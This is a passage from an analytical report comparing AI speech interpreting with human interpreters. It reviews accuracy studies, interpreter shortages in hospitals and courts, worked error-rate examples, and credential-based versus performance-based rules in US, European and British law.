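Even with the same people and the same speech, the result depends on what the markers score. When Ding's experts rated the quality of the Chinese, the best machine beat only 11 of the 26 interpreters on each part of the speech, and none on the interview. The scores for meaning also depend on how much weight minor errors carry. When Ding recalculated them with minor errors counting for more, for less or for nothing, the system that had done best on the speech beat between 15 and 22 of the interpreters there, and between 3 and 6 on the interview. The system therefore conveyed the meaning of a prepared speech better than most of the interpreters under all these weightings, but the figure of 22 out of 26 is less certain.

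Ding left out delivery because most of the systems produced text rather than speech. That is sensible for comparing meaning, but LingualAI's largest shortfall was in fluency, so a system could do well on a test like Ding's and still be hard to listen to.

Another approach is to test whether listeners understood. Matsushita (2026), in *Understanding AI interpreting in context*, played a climate press conference to 56 current and former journalists in Japan. Half heard a leading professional interpreter, and half heard the February 2025 version of an AI system from the company KUDO. On the ten questions that followed, those who heard the interpreter averaged 4.5 correct answers, and those who heard the AI averaged 3.7.

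The gap could be chance. A rough calculation puts its 95% confidence interval at about 0.1 to 1.5 points, assuming a journalist's answers to different questions are unrelated. But some people remember speeches better than others, which would widen the interval, possibly enough to include zero. Even an excellent interpreter's listeners got more than half the questions wrong. Without a group that heard the original speech in a language they knew well, we can't tell how much of this was due to the interpreting and how much to the difficulty of the questions.

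The AI's listeners did better on two questions, and one of these shows how a test can penalise good interpreting. The speaker mentioned a "clean energy boom" four times. The AI translated the phrase literally each time, while the interpreter chose more polished Japanese expressions, perhaps because "boom" sounds informal in Japanese. Of the AI's 28 listeners, 18 chose the correct answer, "growth of the clean energy industry", compared with 7 of the interpreter's 28. Matsushita suggests that the literal wording was easier to match to the answer.

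Automatic scores are cheaper than ratings by experts or listeners, but they can rank systems differently. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EviSI*, had professional interpreters rate six commercial speech translation systems. From English into Chinese, two versions of the scoring program COMET ordered only 9 of the 15 pairs of systems the same way the interpreters did. Random guessing would match 7 or 8 on average. A hospital that chose an app by its COMET score could easily pick the worse one.

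The results of the three tests in clinics and mock trials depend on different choices. Feinberg and colleagues found such a large overall gap that stricter marking or somewhat weaker interpreters probably wouldn't remove it, but a better app might. Whether LingualAI matched the interpreters depends heavily on which quality is compared and how wide a margin counts as a match. Braun and Singureanu's scores are good evidence that the machine they tested was unfit for court, because it garbled or dropped whole questions. They are weaker evidence of how far it fell short of court interpreters, because none took the test.

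### Systems that nobody has compared with interpreters

These comparisons lag behind the technology. Ding used versions from February 2026, Feinberg and colleagues used Google Translate in early 2026, and the Warsaw and KUDO tests date from 2025. Newer systems may be much better. The German translation company DeepL launched a speech model called Aure v2 on 26 November (DeepL, 2026). EconoTimes' *DeepL Launches Aure v2, Says Median Translation Delay Fell 50%* (2026) reports that the model outperformed six competing systems in the company's internal tests, but that DeepL didn't publish its method or say what counted as an error. According to CoRRiENTE's *DeepL、音声AI翻訳モデル「Aure v2」を発表* (2026), one of the systems DeepL compared it with was Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate.

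There seems to be no published test of Aure v2 or Gemini 3.5 Live Translate against professional interpreters, and beating other machines doesn't show how a system compares with a person. Ding excluded OpenAI's real-time speech service and Meta's SeamlessM4T because they are tools for developers rather than finished products. Ding also left out Wordly and KUDO, which sell mainly to organisations, so the evidence on those two comes from the WHO evaluation and the press conference test. According to Ding, Cheng and colleagues explicitly claimed human parity for an English–Chinese system in 2024, but took their human benchmark from earlier literature instead of having interpreters work on the same speeches.

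Researchers could fill some of these gaps with fairly little work. Ding plans to publish the transcripts, scores and marking rules, so someone could test a newer system on the same two recordings and mark only its output, without repeating the human tests. The recordings are public, though, and a newer model may have been trained on them, so a new interview would be a safer test.

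## Should AI be compared with a professional or with whoever would otherwise interpret?

Most of the tests described so far compared AI with trained interpreters, and the AI usually did worse. Those results may be little help to a nurse who needs an Amharic interpreter at nine in the evening, when the telephone service has none. If the app is banned until it matches a professional, the patient's daughter will interpret instead, and she may do it worse than the app.

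The argument for comparing AI with whoever would otherwise interpret depends on no professional being available and on the AI doing better than that person. Hospitals have little data on either point, and whether a professional is available depends partly on what the hospital is willing to pay.

### How often is there no professional?

Hospitals tend to count how many interpreters they book but not how many patients needed one and went without. St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025 (Mc Donagh, 2026, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*). That is about one booking for every 57 emergency visits, outpatient appointments, day cases and inpatient discharges combined, based on the hospital's figures for 2024. Nobody can tell whether that is nearly enough or far too few without knowing how many of those patients spoke little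 English.

Bookings give some idea of where the gaps are. Mc Donagh reports in *Dublin hospital hired interpreters for foreign-language patients nearly 11,000 times* that more than 90% of 10,793 bookings over 17 months at Tallaght University Hospital, also in Dublin, were for outpatients. That leaves at most about two a day for the emergency department and all the wards. In Northern Ireland, the 12 heaviest users of the health service's interpreters in 2025–26 included maternity, radiology and physiotherapy departments but no emergency department, according to BSO, which runs the service. Imperial College London's *AI to improve hospital discharge communication* describes a London hospital trust where staff don't consistently use professional interpreters, particularly at discharge, and often give patients information in English or through informal translation.

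Counting requests can also understate the need. KFF Health News' *Language Service Cutbacks Raise Fear of Medical Errors, Misdiagnoses, Deaths* reports that people with limited English in the United States have been asking for language services less often, which health care advocates attribute partly to the immigration crackdown. A hospital could therefore meet every request and still leave many patients without an interpreter.

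Courts in England and Wales publish more data. Sackman (2025), in *Government response to the Public Services Committee's report on Interpreting services*, reports that 96% of interpreter requests succeeded in the last quarter of 2024. With 53,133 requests, that means roughly 2,000 failures in three months. Sackman, the courts minister, also gives a figure of 0.7% for the whole year. In one place she describes it as the share of all trials that were delayed for lack of an interpreter, and in another as the share of ineffective trials (those that didn't go ahead as planned) that had this cause. The second would be a much smaller problem. The House of Lords committee she was answering had "low confidence" in the ministry's data.

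The shortage is plainer in Cook County, which includes Chicago and has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters. Austin (2026), in *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice*, links the problem to low pay and stressful conditions. When no interpreter comes, though, a judge can usually postpone the hearing. The alternative to AI is then a delay, which might last an afternoon for one defendant but keep another in jail for several more weeks.

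### What AI would do to the error rate

In this invented example, professionals make a consequential error in 5% of visits, ad hoc interpreters in 20% and an AI in 10%. Professionals cover 40% of visits and ad hoc interpreters cover the rest. The hospital has three options.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Visits with a consequential error |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% | 14% |
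| Use AI everywhere | 1 × 10% | 10% |
| Use AI only in the gaps | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% | 8% |

Under a rule that AI must match professionals, the hospital could not use this AI, which makes consequential errors in 10% of visits, compared with 5% for professionals. The hospital's overall rate would stay at 14%. Using the AI only when no professional is available would lower that to 8%, which is 60 fewer visits with a consequential error in every 1,000. But comparing the AI with the hospital's current average would also lead to a mistake. Because 10% is better than 14%, the hospital might replace everyone with the AI, including the professionals, and end up at 10% instead of 8%.

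Whether using AI for every visit would reduce errors depends on how many visits professionals already cover. If they cover a fraction c of visits, the present error rate is 5c + 20(1 − c), or 20 − 15c, as a percentage. This equals the AI's 10% when c is two-thirds, so using AI for every visit is better than the present arrangement only if professionals cover less than that. The hospital could also cut its error rate from 14% to 8% without AI, by doubling the share of visits that professionals cover from 40% to 80%.

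The example treats all visits alike. If professionals mostly work in scheduled clinics, this makes the present arrangement look better than it is, because an error in an emergency department or at discharge may well do more harm than one at a physiotherapy appointment. A hospital would therefore want to calculate these rates separately for each kind of visit.

The weakest assumption is that the AI makes half as many consequential errors as a relative. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing an app with patients' relatives on the same conversations. Ad hoc interpreters and Google Translate both did much worse than professionals in the studies described earlier, but those studies differ too much to show which of the two is better. Researchers could find out by adding an app to an experiment like the Sydney police interview.

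### Languages where everyone does badly

The argument from alternatives seems as if it should work best for rare languages, because professionals are hardest to find. But AI may also perform worst in those languages, as Google Translate did in Burmese.

Suppose that professionals cover only 10% of visits in a rare language and make consequential errors in 15% of those visits, three times the earlier rate. The rate for ad hoc interpreters stays at 20%, because a daughter who grew up speaking both languages is presumably no worse at interpreting when one of them is rare. Assume the rate is 60% when nobody interprets.

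| AI's error rate, and who else could interpret | Now | AI only in the gaps | AI everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18%, a relative | 19.5% | 17.7% | 18% |
| 30%, a relative | 19.5% | 28.5% | 30% |
| 30%, nobody | 55.5% | 28.5% | 30% |

In the first row, the AI makes little difference. In the second, it makes interpreting considerably worse, even though the hospital uses it only when no professional is available. In the third, the same AI halves the error rate. To decide whether to approve an app for this language, a hospital therefore needs to know whether patients usually bring someone who speaks English. A relative may also be a bad choice for other reasons, for example if the patient needs to talk about violence at home.

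The best cases for AI are probably languages that are common worldwide but rare locally. The United States has many Spanish interpreters, but Spanish ranks only twentieth on BSO's list of languages requested in the west of Northern Ireland, with 36 requests in a year against 1,674 for Polish. A hospital there may struggle to find a Spanish interpreter at night, while an app's Spanish is as good in Derry as in Houston. Apps are less useful for Amharic, which they handle less well.

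Russian is the second most requested language at St James's, but Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate did less well in Russian than in Spanish or Chinese when translating written discharge instructions. Newer systems may have closed the gap, but a hospital shouldn't assume that an app is good at a language just because many of its patients speak it.

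### When a stopgap becomes the normal service

Critics of the argument from alternatives reply that policy can reduce shortages. In October 2024 the Ministry of Justice raised the minimum booking for face-to-face court interpreters to two hours, which makes short jobs more worthwhile. The success rate for requests rose from 90% in the previous quarter to 96% in that one, and Sackman credits the change with part of the improvement. This is only one quarter, and complaints rose by 83% in the same period, but it suggests that some interpreters had been unavailable only because the work paid too little.

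A hospital can also pay for human interpreters to be available at night. Metro North Health's *On-demand video interpreter service reducing barriers to healthcare* (2025) describes a Queensland emergency department that is trying out human interpreters by video and phone around the clock. A similar trial had an average wait of 36 seconds. Waits could still be long for rare languages, but for many patients such a service would remove the gap that the AI was meant to fill.

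Using AI to fill gaps in professional interpreting makes this kind of spending harder to justify. At the $40 to $100 that Haynes's prices imply for a twenty-minute call, moving 100 visits from relatives to telephone interpreters costs $4,000 to $10,000. On the invented rates from the first example, this prevents consequential errors in 15 visits, at about $270 to $670 each. If AI already interprets those visits, switching to telephone interpreters prevents such errors in only 5, at $800 to $2,000 each. A conscientious manager might then spend the money on something else, and without more hiring the gaps become permanent.

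How much this matters depends on how much professional coverage the hospital had before the AI arrived. Using the same invented rates, we can calculate how far that coverage could fall before patients are worse off than they were without the AI.

| Professional coverage before AI | Error rate before AI | Error rate with AI in the gaps | Patients end up worse off if coverage falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
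| 40% | 14% | 8% | No such level |
| 80% | 8% | 6% | 40% |
| 90% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 70% |

If the hospital with 40% coverage sacked every interpreter, its patients would still be better off than before, at 10%, though worse off than if the interpreters had stayed. The hospital with 90% coverage gains one percentage point from the AI and would lose that gain if coverage dropped to 70%. So the worry about displacement is strongest where interpreting services are already good, and fairly weak where relatives do most of the interpreting, provided the AI is better than the relatives.

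There is clear evidence that hospitals cut interpreters when they have a cheaper alternative. Newsday reports that South Shore University Hospital in New York State closed its 12-person interpreting team after 22 years and turned to phone and digital services, with plans to use bilingual staff as well. MetroWest Medical Center in Massachusetts replaced in-person interpreting with phone and video, according to Framingham Source. In Center for Health Journalism's *Spanish Interpreters in San Francisco Juggle Heavy Work Loads*, an interpreter at the University of California, San Francisco, says the university has eliminated the posts of some colleagues who retired and hasn't hired anyone for over three years.

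These cases are weak evidence about AI because phone and video services usually have a human interpreter on the line, who may be just as accurate. But the cuts show that a hospital can close a team without proof that the replacement is equally good.

There is more direct evidence, though mostly anecdotal, that AI spreads to cases where a professional was available. A presentation published by CIOL, the British professional body for linguists, gives frontline workers' reasons for using AI. A counsellor used Google Translate because interpreters had repeatedly failed to appear. An emergency doctor complained that the phones have bad reception and that it sometimes takes ten minutes "just to find a cordless handset". The doctor's department could reach an interpreter but was short of phones, which would be cheap to supply.

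Cronin and Kelly argue in *AI translation is Replacing Interpreters in GP Care* that AI is displacing interpreters in general practice, and they want doctors to stop using tools that weren't designed and tested for medical interpreting. Money can also be the motive from the start. Murphy (2026) reports in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* that the Irish Courts Service, which spends about €4 million a year on interpreting and translation, is considering AI to reduce that cost. Haynes notes that vendors claim AI-assisted work cuts costs by 50% to 70%. None of this proves that approving AI to fill gaps in interpreter coverage has caused a hospital to lose interpreters, but it would be naive to assume that hospitals won't lose them this way.

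### A different comparator for each task

Many hospitals try to contain the problem by limiting AI to certain tasks. The SAFE AI Task Force, an interpreting industry group, has released a toolkit for this with the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology. MultiLingual's *SAFE AI Task Force and CoSET Release "AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit"* describes how the toolkit helps hospitals score each use by risk and define when staff should bring in a human interpreter. The right comparator depends on how long the conversation can wait as well as on risk, because a professional who is free tomorrow morning is a real alternative only for some tasks.

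A hospital could reasonably use an app for scheduling even when an interpreter is available, because a text message can correct a wrong appointment time. American federal guidance leaves more room for AI in administrative tasks than in clinical or legal ones, and vendors aim at the same market. Salivio (2026), in *Word360 launches Wondaa AI interpreter app for NHS*, describes an app meant for check-ins, appointments and "standard instructions". The last category needs scrutiny because it includes telling a patient to take two tablets every six hours as well as telling them where to park.

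Before consenting to planned surgery, a patient has to understand the risks and the alternatives, and can't easily undo the operation afterwards. The consent conversation can nearly always wait a day, so AI should be compared with the professional interpreter the hospital could book for tomorrow, even if the only person available today is a relative.

Emergency triage is harder because both errors and delays can be disastrous. Comms Room's *New chatbot tackles language barriers in emergency departments* cites an emergency doctor in Sydney who finds it hard to call an interpreter during a triage assessment of three to five minutes. Here a translation app should be compared with whatever else staff can use in the first minute. It would be sensible to start with the app and call an interpreter at the same time. Staff could also let the app's translation move a patient up the queue but not down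 it. If the app wrongly reports chest pain, the patient gets an unnecessary heart tracing, but if it mistranslates chest pain as indigestion, the patient could die in the waiting room.

Southern Trust's *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (2024) describes handheld devices in Northern Ireland for patients who arrive without an interpreter at two emergency departments and some GP practices. The pilot was due to run from September 2024 to March 2025, according to Digital Health's *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland* (2024). In BBC's *Translation tech tackles health language barriers*, a receptionist recalls using the device to learn that a Polish patient was worried about chest pain. The lead nurse says that staff still use in-person and telephone interpreters, and turn to the device when those services are stretched.

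St James's wants a tool for a similar purpose. According to Mc Donagh, its procurement documents specify urgent situations and short appointments in which patients answer quick questions about their medical history. But a mistake in interpreting even a quick question can be dangerous, as when an interpreter left out a question about allergies in Flores and colleagues' recordings. Mc Donagh's article gives no maximum error rate for the tool, and Southern Trust reports "overwhelmingly positive" feedback rather than a count of errors. Staff satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, as the Californian recordings showed.

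Emerson (2026), in *Lost in translation*, a December column in the Irish Times, suggests that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. This is plausible if the difficulty is noise, pain and hurry, but it doesn't follow if the AI is acceptable there only because the alternative is so bad. An outpatient clinic is quieter, but it can book an interpreter three weeks ahead, so an app that is acceptable in the emergency department might not be acceptable in the clinic.

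Other hospitals choose between AI and a professional interpreter based on the type of conversation or the patient's wishes. Monash Health's *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals* reserves a role for professionals when care is complex or a conversation is sensitive. The Hillingdon Hospitals' *Additional translation tool supports better patient care* describes live machine translation for patients, who can still have an in-person interpreter booked if they want one. Leaving the choice to patients is risky if they don't know they can ask for an interpreter or are afraid to.

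Conversations can also change category partway through. For example, a receptionist is using the app to confirm an appointment when the patient mentions that she has stopped taking her blood thinner. The receptionist has to recognise that the conversation is no longer just about scheduling, which is possible only if the app translates the remark correctly. Staff therefore need a quick way to bring in a human interpreter, and a habit of doing so when anything medical comes up.

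A hospital could monitor the spread of an app at little expense. Each time staff open it, they could record the language, the task and whether they tried to reach an interpreter first. Heavy use in Burmese at midnight is what the hospital intended, but if use is growing fastest in Polish on weekday mornings, the app is probably replacing interpreters the hospital could have called.

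## How do laws and regulators use human performance as a standard?

American rules on interpreting are mostly credential rules, which require a certain kind of person, such as someone who has passed an exam. A hospital that relies on an app could therefore break the law even after proving that the app makes fewer errors than patients' relatives. A performance rule instead sets a level of accuracy or safety and allows any person or machine that reaches it. "As good as a qualified human" is a performance rule, but applying it requires a credential rule to determine which humans are qualified.

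The two kinds of rule can lead to opposite decisions. A credential rule allows a certified interpreter who makes 30 errors in a visit to work, but not an app that makes 10. A performance rule could do the reverse, but only if someone had counted the errors. Hospitals and courts rarely count them, which is probably one reason lawmakers have relied on credentials.

### Certified persons in American federal courts

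The Court Interpreters Act is a credential rule. According to U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Interpreters*, it makes the director of the courts' administrative office responsible for certifying the "persons who may serve as certified interpreters". The Act covers cases that the US government brings, including federal prosecutions, but not lawsuits between two companies.

Under the Court Interpreters Act, a federal judge must use a certified interpreter if one is reasonably available. If not, the judge may use an "otherwise qualified" interpreter, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina. When Congress passed the Act in 1978, the fallback was an "otherwise competent" interpreter. Neither phrase specifies a maximum error rate. Because the federal courts now offer their certification exam only in Spanish, judges normally use the fallback for most other languages.

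The courts also pay more for better credentials. Since October 2026 they have paid certified interpreters $617 for a full day, 62% more than the $382 they pay "language skilled" interpreters, who lack certification. A judge still can't choose the cheaper interpreter to save money when a certified one is reasonably available. An app would be cheaper than either, but the Act has no provision for certifying software, even if it could pass the oral exam.

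### Qualified interpreters and human review in health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that take federal money. According to the National Health Law Program (2025), an American advocacy organisation, the ban also covers unintentional discrimination, so a hospital that leaves patients without language services can violate it without intending to discriminate.

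The regulations under Section 1557 mix the two kinds of rule. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines a qualified interpreter mainly by ability, including the ability to preserve the "tone, sentiment, and emotional level" of the original. Software could in principle do much of this. But the definition also covers professional ethics and refers to an interpreter "who" does these things. A vendor could argue that an accurate and secure app qualifies, though a court would probably take the definition to mean a person. The definition specifies no test or score, so hospitals have a good deal of freedom to decide which people meet it.

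eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions could easily meet all three conditions. The requirement applies however accurate the software is, so a tool that makes one error in 10,000 sentences needs the same review as one that makes an error in every ten.

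The regulations define machine translation as text-based, "sometimes with an option for audio input or output". This definition seems to include a typical interpreting app, which turns speech into text before translating it. Nobody can review the translation of live speech in time, so the hospital still has to offer a qualified interpreter for the conversation, although the patient may decline.

The exceptions also favour people over machines. In an emergency, an untrained adult may interpret temporarily, provided that a qualified interpreter later confirms or adds to what that person conveyed. The rule has no such exception for apps, so staff treating a patient who can't breathe may ask a bilingual visitor to interpret but have no clear permission to use an app that might do it better.

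The regulators did set performance requirements for remote interpreting equipment. Video must not have lags, blurry images or irregular pauses, and voices must be clear. These requirements contain no numbers either, but a nurse can notice a frozen screen without knowing the patient's language, whereas she would need to know Amharic to notice that a "not" was missing from the Amharic interpretation.

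The rule's language provisions were still in the regulations in July 2026. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports that a federal court struck down the rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025 and that the health department announced in June 2026 that it wouldn't enforce them.

### American attempts to allow machines

The federal government has encouraged its agencies to use AI for translation, mainly to save money. The Justice Department withdrew its older guidance on language access in 2025, after President Trump issued an executive order on English as the official language, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. That July the department told other agencies to consider English-only services where the law allows them. It also recommended "responsible use of artificial intelligence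 and machine translation", as quoted in Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’*.

The word "responsible" does not set a level of accuracy, though even a mediocre translation may be better than an English-only letter. The Department of Justice also suspended its language access website until it issues new guidance (*Limited English Proficiency*, 2025). None of this changed the law for hospitals or state courts. According to the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*, the order and the memo apply only to federal agencies, so organisations that receive federal money keep their existing duties.

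Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 292* would have let judges allow AI translation in civil and criminal cases. Slator's *Proposed Wisconsin Bill Could See Courts Introduce AI Interpreting and Translation* quotes the bill as permitting the technology "in lieu of or in addition to an interpreter". The legislature's analysis doesn't mention an accuracy test that a system would have to pass first. The bill would therefore have removed the credential requirement without replacing it with a performance requirement, and each judge would have had to decide whether a system was good enough.

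ACLU of Wisconsin's *AB 292/SB 295* (2025) opposed the bill over concerns about errors, privacy breaches and the constitutional right to a fair trial. All 23 sponsors were Republicans, and the bill failed in March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025).

California courts already use AI translation. Chang (2026), in *Automated Translation Errors in California Courts Raise Concerns*, reports that 35 legal and community groups called for a halt to AI court translations that no qualified human has reviewed. The Orange County Superior Court does use reviewers and has published their findings. Runyon, in *AI in court translation*, describes a tool the court built for written documents, starting with low-risk material such as educational texts and video scripts. Certified translators scored each output.

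| Result | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as it was | 80% | 57% |
| Needed minor corrections | 17% | 39% |
| Contained major errors | 3% | 4% |

The Vietnamese output needed more than twice as many corrections as the Spanish output, but major errors were almost as common in Spanish. When a person must review the output, the first row matters most to a court because it shows how much work the tool saves. The last row would matter most if there were no reviewer, and the Spanish tool would then be hardly safer than the Vietnamese one. Requiring human review also lets a court use a tool well before the tool can match a translator.

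The National Center for State Courts, which manages the states' shared interpreting exams, recommends in its guide (Spulak, 2025, in *Machine Translation*) that courts use only qualified human interpreters in the courtroom and restrict machine translation elsewhere to brief, simple exchanges. Staff might use it to tell someone where the toilets are, but telling someone where to file court papers is riskier because a person who goes to the wrong place could miss a deadline. Spulak would also require informed consent, a complaints procedure and a stored record of the tool's input and output.

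These restrictions rest on a judgement about performance. Spulak writes that machine translation was not yet good enough in 2025 to convey complex legal information, and wants courts to keep re-evaluating the technology. The evidence includes a test published in 2021, in which Google Translate's accuracy on emergency department instructions ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. Spulak argues that even a 6% error rate could have serious consequences if the errors affected a hearing date or the terms of a settlement. This is true, but the guide gives no matching figure for human translators, who also make such errors. Courts need that comparison, or at least a stated accuracy threshold, to know when to lift a ban based on accuracy.

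The guide does contain another comparator, the English speaker. State courts have to provide people who have limited English with information equivalent to what English speakers receive. This is stricter than matching an interpreter, because an English speaker hears the judge directly and loses nothing in translation.

### Europe's "comparable" conditions for courts

In June 2026 the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, adopted the *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings* (2026) from its commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ). The guidelines advise national courts and are not legally binding. For human interpreters, they recommend credentials: recognised training, preferably at a university, and official registers. For technology, they recommend something closer to a performance standard. The technology should help provide communication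 conditions "comparable to those of professionally interpreted in-person proceedings", particularly where AI does some or all of the interpreting.

CEPEJ's standard is the closest that any of the official texts on interpreting comes to "as good as a qualified human". It is fairly demanding because the comparison is with a professional in the room rather than one on a bad video link. But CEPEJ doesn't define "comparable", so a court would still have to choose what to measure, how large a shortfall to tolerate and which professionals to test. The standard also covers conditions of communication, including being able to hear, follow and interrupt, so a very accurate system could still fail if the defendant had no way to interrupt it.

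Guideline 5 uses a different comparator, since its quality checks aim to make conditions comparable to those of a hearing in a single language. A professional interpreter may not achieve that, for example when a defendant on a video link misses some of what the lawyers say. An AI system could therefore match a professional interpreter and still fall short of Guideline 5.

Guideline 4 covers cases where no qualified interpreter is available within a reasonable time. CEPEJ's suggestions include remote interpreting, an authorised interpreter from another country, someone from a university and, as a last resort, relay interpreting. In relay, one person might interpret from Kyrgyz into Russian and another from Russian into German. In CEPEJ's example of an urgent hearing that needs a Tigré interpreter, a bilingual member of the community interprets. The judge checks that the person is independent,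 the lawyers ask short questions, and the court records the session if the law allows it.

AI isn't on this list, but the list is not exhaustive, so a court could argue that AI belongs there. Still, it is striking that CEPEJ accepts an untrained bilingual person, with safeguards, in the situation where the case for using AI is strongest. This may be because a judge can question a person about their experience and loyalties before the hearing. There may also be no usable AI system for Tigré.

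Guideline 14 requires AI systems to have human oversight and, where necessary, a way to check or correct their output. CEPEJ urges particular caution with live speech, where meaning can depend on context and the speaker's intention. Guideline 15 recommends documenting how interpreting was done and periodically reviewing the use of technology. Elsewhere, CEPEJ recommends that recordings include both the original speech and the interpretation. If courts did this routinely, they would collect the evidence needed to decide what "comparable" should mean for both human and machine interpreting.

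### The right to a human interpreter

AUSIT, the Australian professional body for interpreters and translators, focuses on who supervises the AI. *AUSIT Position Statement* (Hlavac, 2025) sets out six arrangements, ranging from an interpreter working without AI to AI working alone. In between, an interpreter might use AI to display names and numbers, or monitor the AI's speech and step in to correct it. The scale is useful because testing an AI alone doesn't show how well it works with a supervisor, who may catch its errors or trust it too much.

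AUSIT also wants people to be free to refuse AI without penalty and to switch to a human interpreter at any time. This protection is sensible where interpreters are available, but a hospital that uses an app because it can't reach an interpreter by telephone at nine in the evening can't honour a right to switch. It would have to either let the patient wait or keep interpreters on call, which would reduce its need for the app.

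AUSIT's other main concern is accountability. An interpreter is liable for errors, but it may be unclear who is liable when a machine makes one. According to Hlavac, most Australian government agencies consider the risk unacceptable when nobody is clearly liable. AUSIT's members have an obvious interest in keeping interpreters employed, but this objection would apply even if the machine were more accurate than an interpreter, because an injured patient would still need someone to claim compensation from.

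### "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their life, but the Act doesn't specify that level. The high-risk category covers listed uses in areas such as education and law enforcement, as well as products such as medical devices that need an independent safety assessment. The list doesn't name interpreting, so a hospital's translation app could well fall outside the requirement.

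Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote the European Commission's explanation that accuracy is a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, rather than one particular statistic. Companies must list the measures they used, justify them, and report the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. In most cases they assess their own compliance. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe how to measure performance and to leave the hard decisions about acceptable errors to companies and regulators.

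The Act's preamble also ties the appropriate level to the general state of the art, which adds another comparator. If every Burmese interpreting app is bad, the best one is still the state of the art among apps, although it may be much worse than an interpreter. A Spanish app could match a typical interpreter but be worse than competing apps.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that comparing a system with a person doesn't settle how well the system must perform, because someone still has to choose between the average human and the best, and decide how much better or worse the system may be. They also ask whether it must beat people on one measure or on all of them. Their main example is software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. If 2 people in 1,000 have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is right 99.8% of the time and misses every case. A single accuracy score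 therefore can't show whether the program is any use. Two invented results show what happens when a second measure is added.

| | Dermatologist | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed, out of 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Healthy people referred unnecessarily | 900 | 1,300 |

The AI misses 10 fewer cancers than the dermatologist and refers 400 more healthy people. It does less harm overall only if missing one melanoma is worse than making 40 unnecessary referrals. A regulator can get the figures in the table from the comparison with the dermatologist, but can't use it to decide how many unnecessary referrals are acceptable to avoid one missed melanoma. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some people would deny that any number is right, because choosing one means weighing deaths against the efficiency of a health service.

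Human performance can also be too high or too low a standard. Software that only assists doctors may not need to match a dermatologist. But people can find it harder to challenge an AI's decision than a doctor's, which could justify a higher standard for the AI. When a system does something nobody did before, there is no human performance to compare it with, so regulators have to judge directly how much harm is acceptable.

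Companies have also had trouble knowing when the rules will apply. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk requirements were to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give August 2027 as the date when authorities can start imposing fines of up to €15 million. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements until no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the products. The 2024 timetable may therefore be out of date and is worth checking against later amendments.

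### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer than they would be without these vehicles. A similar law on interpreting would require an app to match a competent interpreter and to reduce the overall number of errors patients are exposed to.

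The standard of a "competent and careful driver" comes from criminal law. British courts convict people of careless driving when they fall below it, and of dangerous driving when they fall far below it. It is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But courts apply it after something has gone wrong, when they know what happened. A regulator that has to approve a self-driving car in advance needs something to measure, and in 2025 the Department for Transport asked for evidence on how to write the safety principles.

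A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, UN Regulation 157, shows how to turn such a phrase into a number. Suppose another car cuts in front at a lower speed. Under certain conditions, for instance that the manoeuvre was visible for long enough, the automated car must avoid a crash whenever

time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The time to collision is how long the cars would take to touch if neither changed speed. A car closing at v metres per second and braking at 6 m/s² needs a gap of v² ÷ 12 metres to avoid touching the car ahead. Without braking, it would cover that gap in v ÷ 12 seconds, which is the first term of the limit. The other 0.35 seconds allows time to react. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. If the gap is smaller, a crash doesn't automatically count as a failure.

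This works because the regulators chose one manoeuvre and worked out what a good driver could do in it. Interpreting regulators could similarly list situations and specify what the system must do in each. If a doctor mumbles a dose, for example, the system must ask for it to be repeated. A formula for the quality of an explanation would be harder to write, but regulators may not need one to guard against the worst mistakes.

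Crash records give a more direct comparison with people. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with human crash rates in the same cities. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injuries. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than the average human driver, though it comes from the company itself. It is weaker evidence that they are safer than a careful and competent driver, because the human crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers.

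Scanlon and colleagues (2022), also at Waymo, tried to address this with a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. They simulated real fatal crashes in Arizona, putting either the system or the model driver in the car that had to respond to another driver's mistake. The system avoided 75% of the collisions, compared with 62.5% for the model driver. This comparison is closer to the British standard, but the result depends on how good the researchers assumed an attentive human would be.

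### A screening trial with a margin

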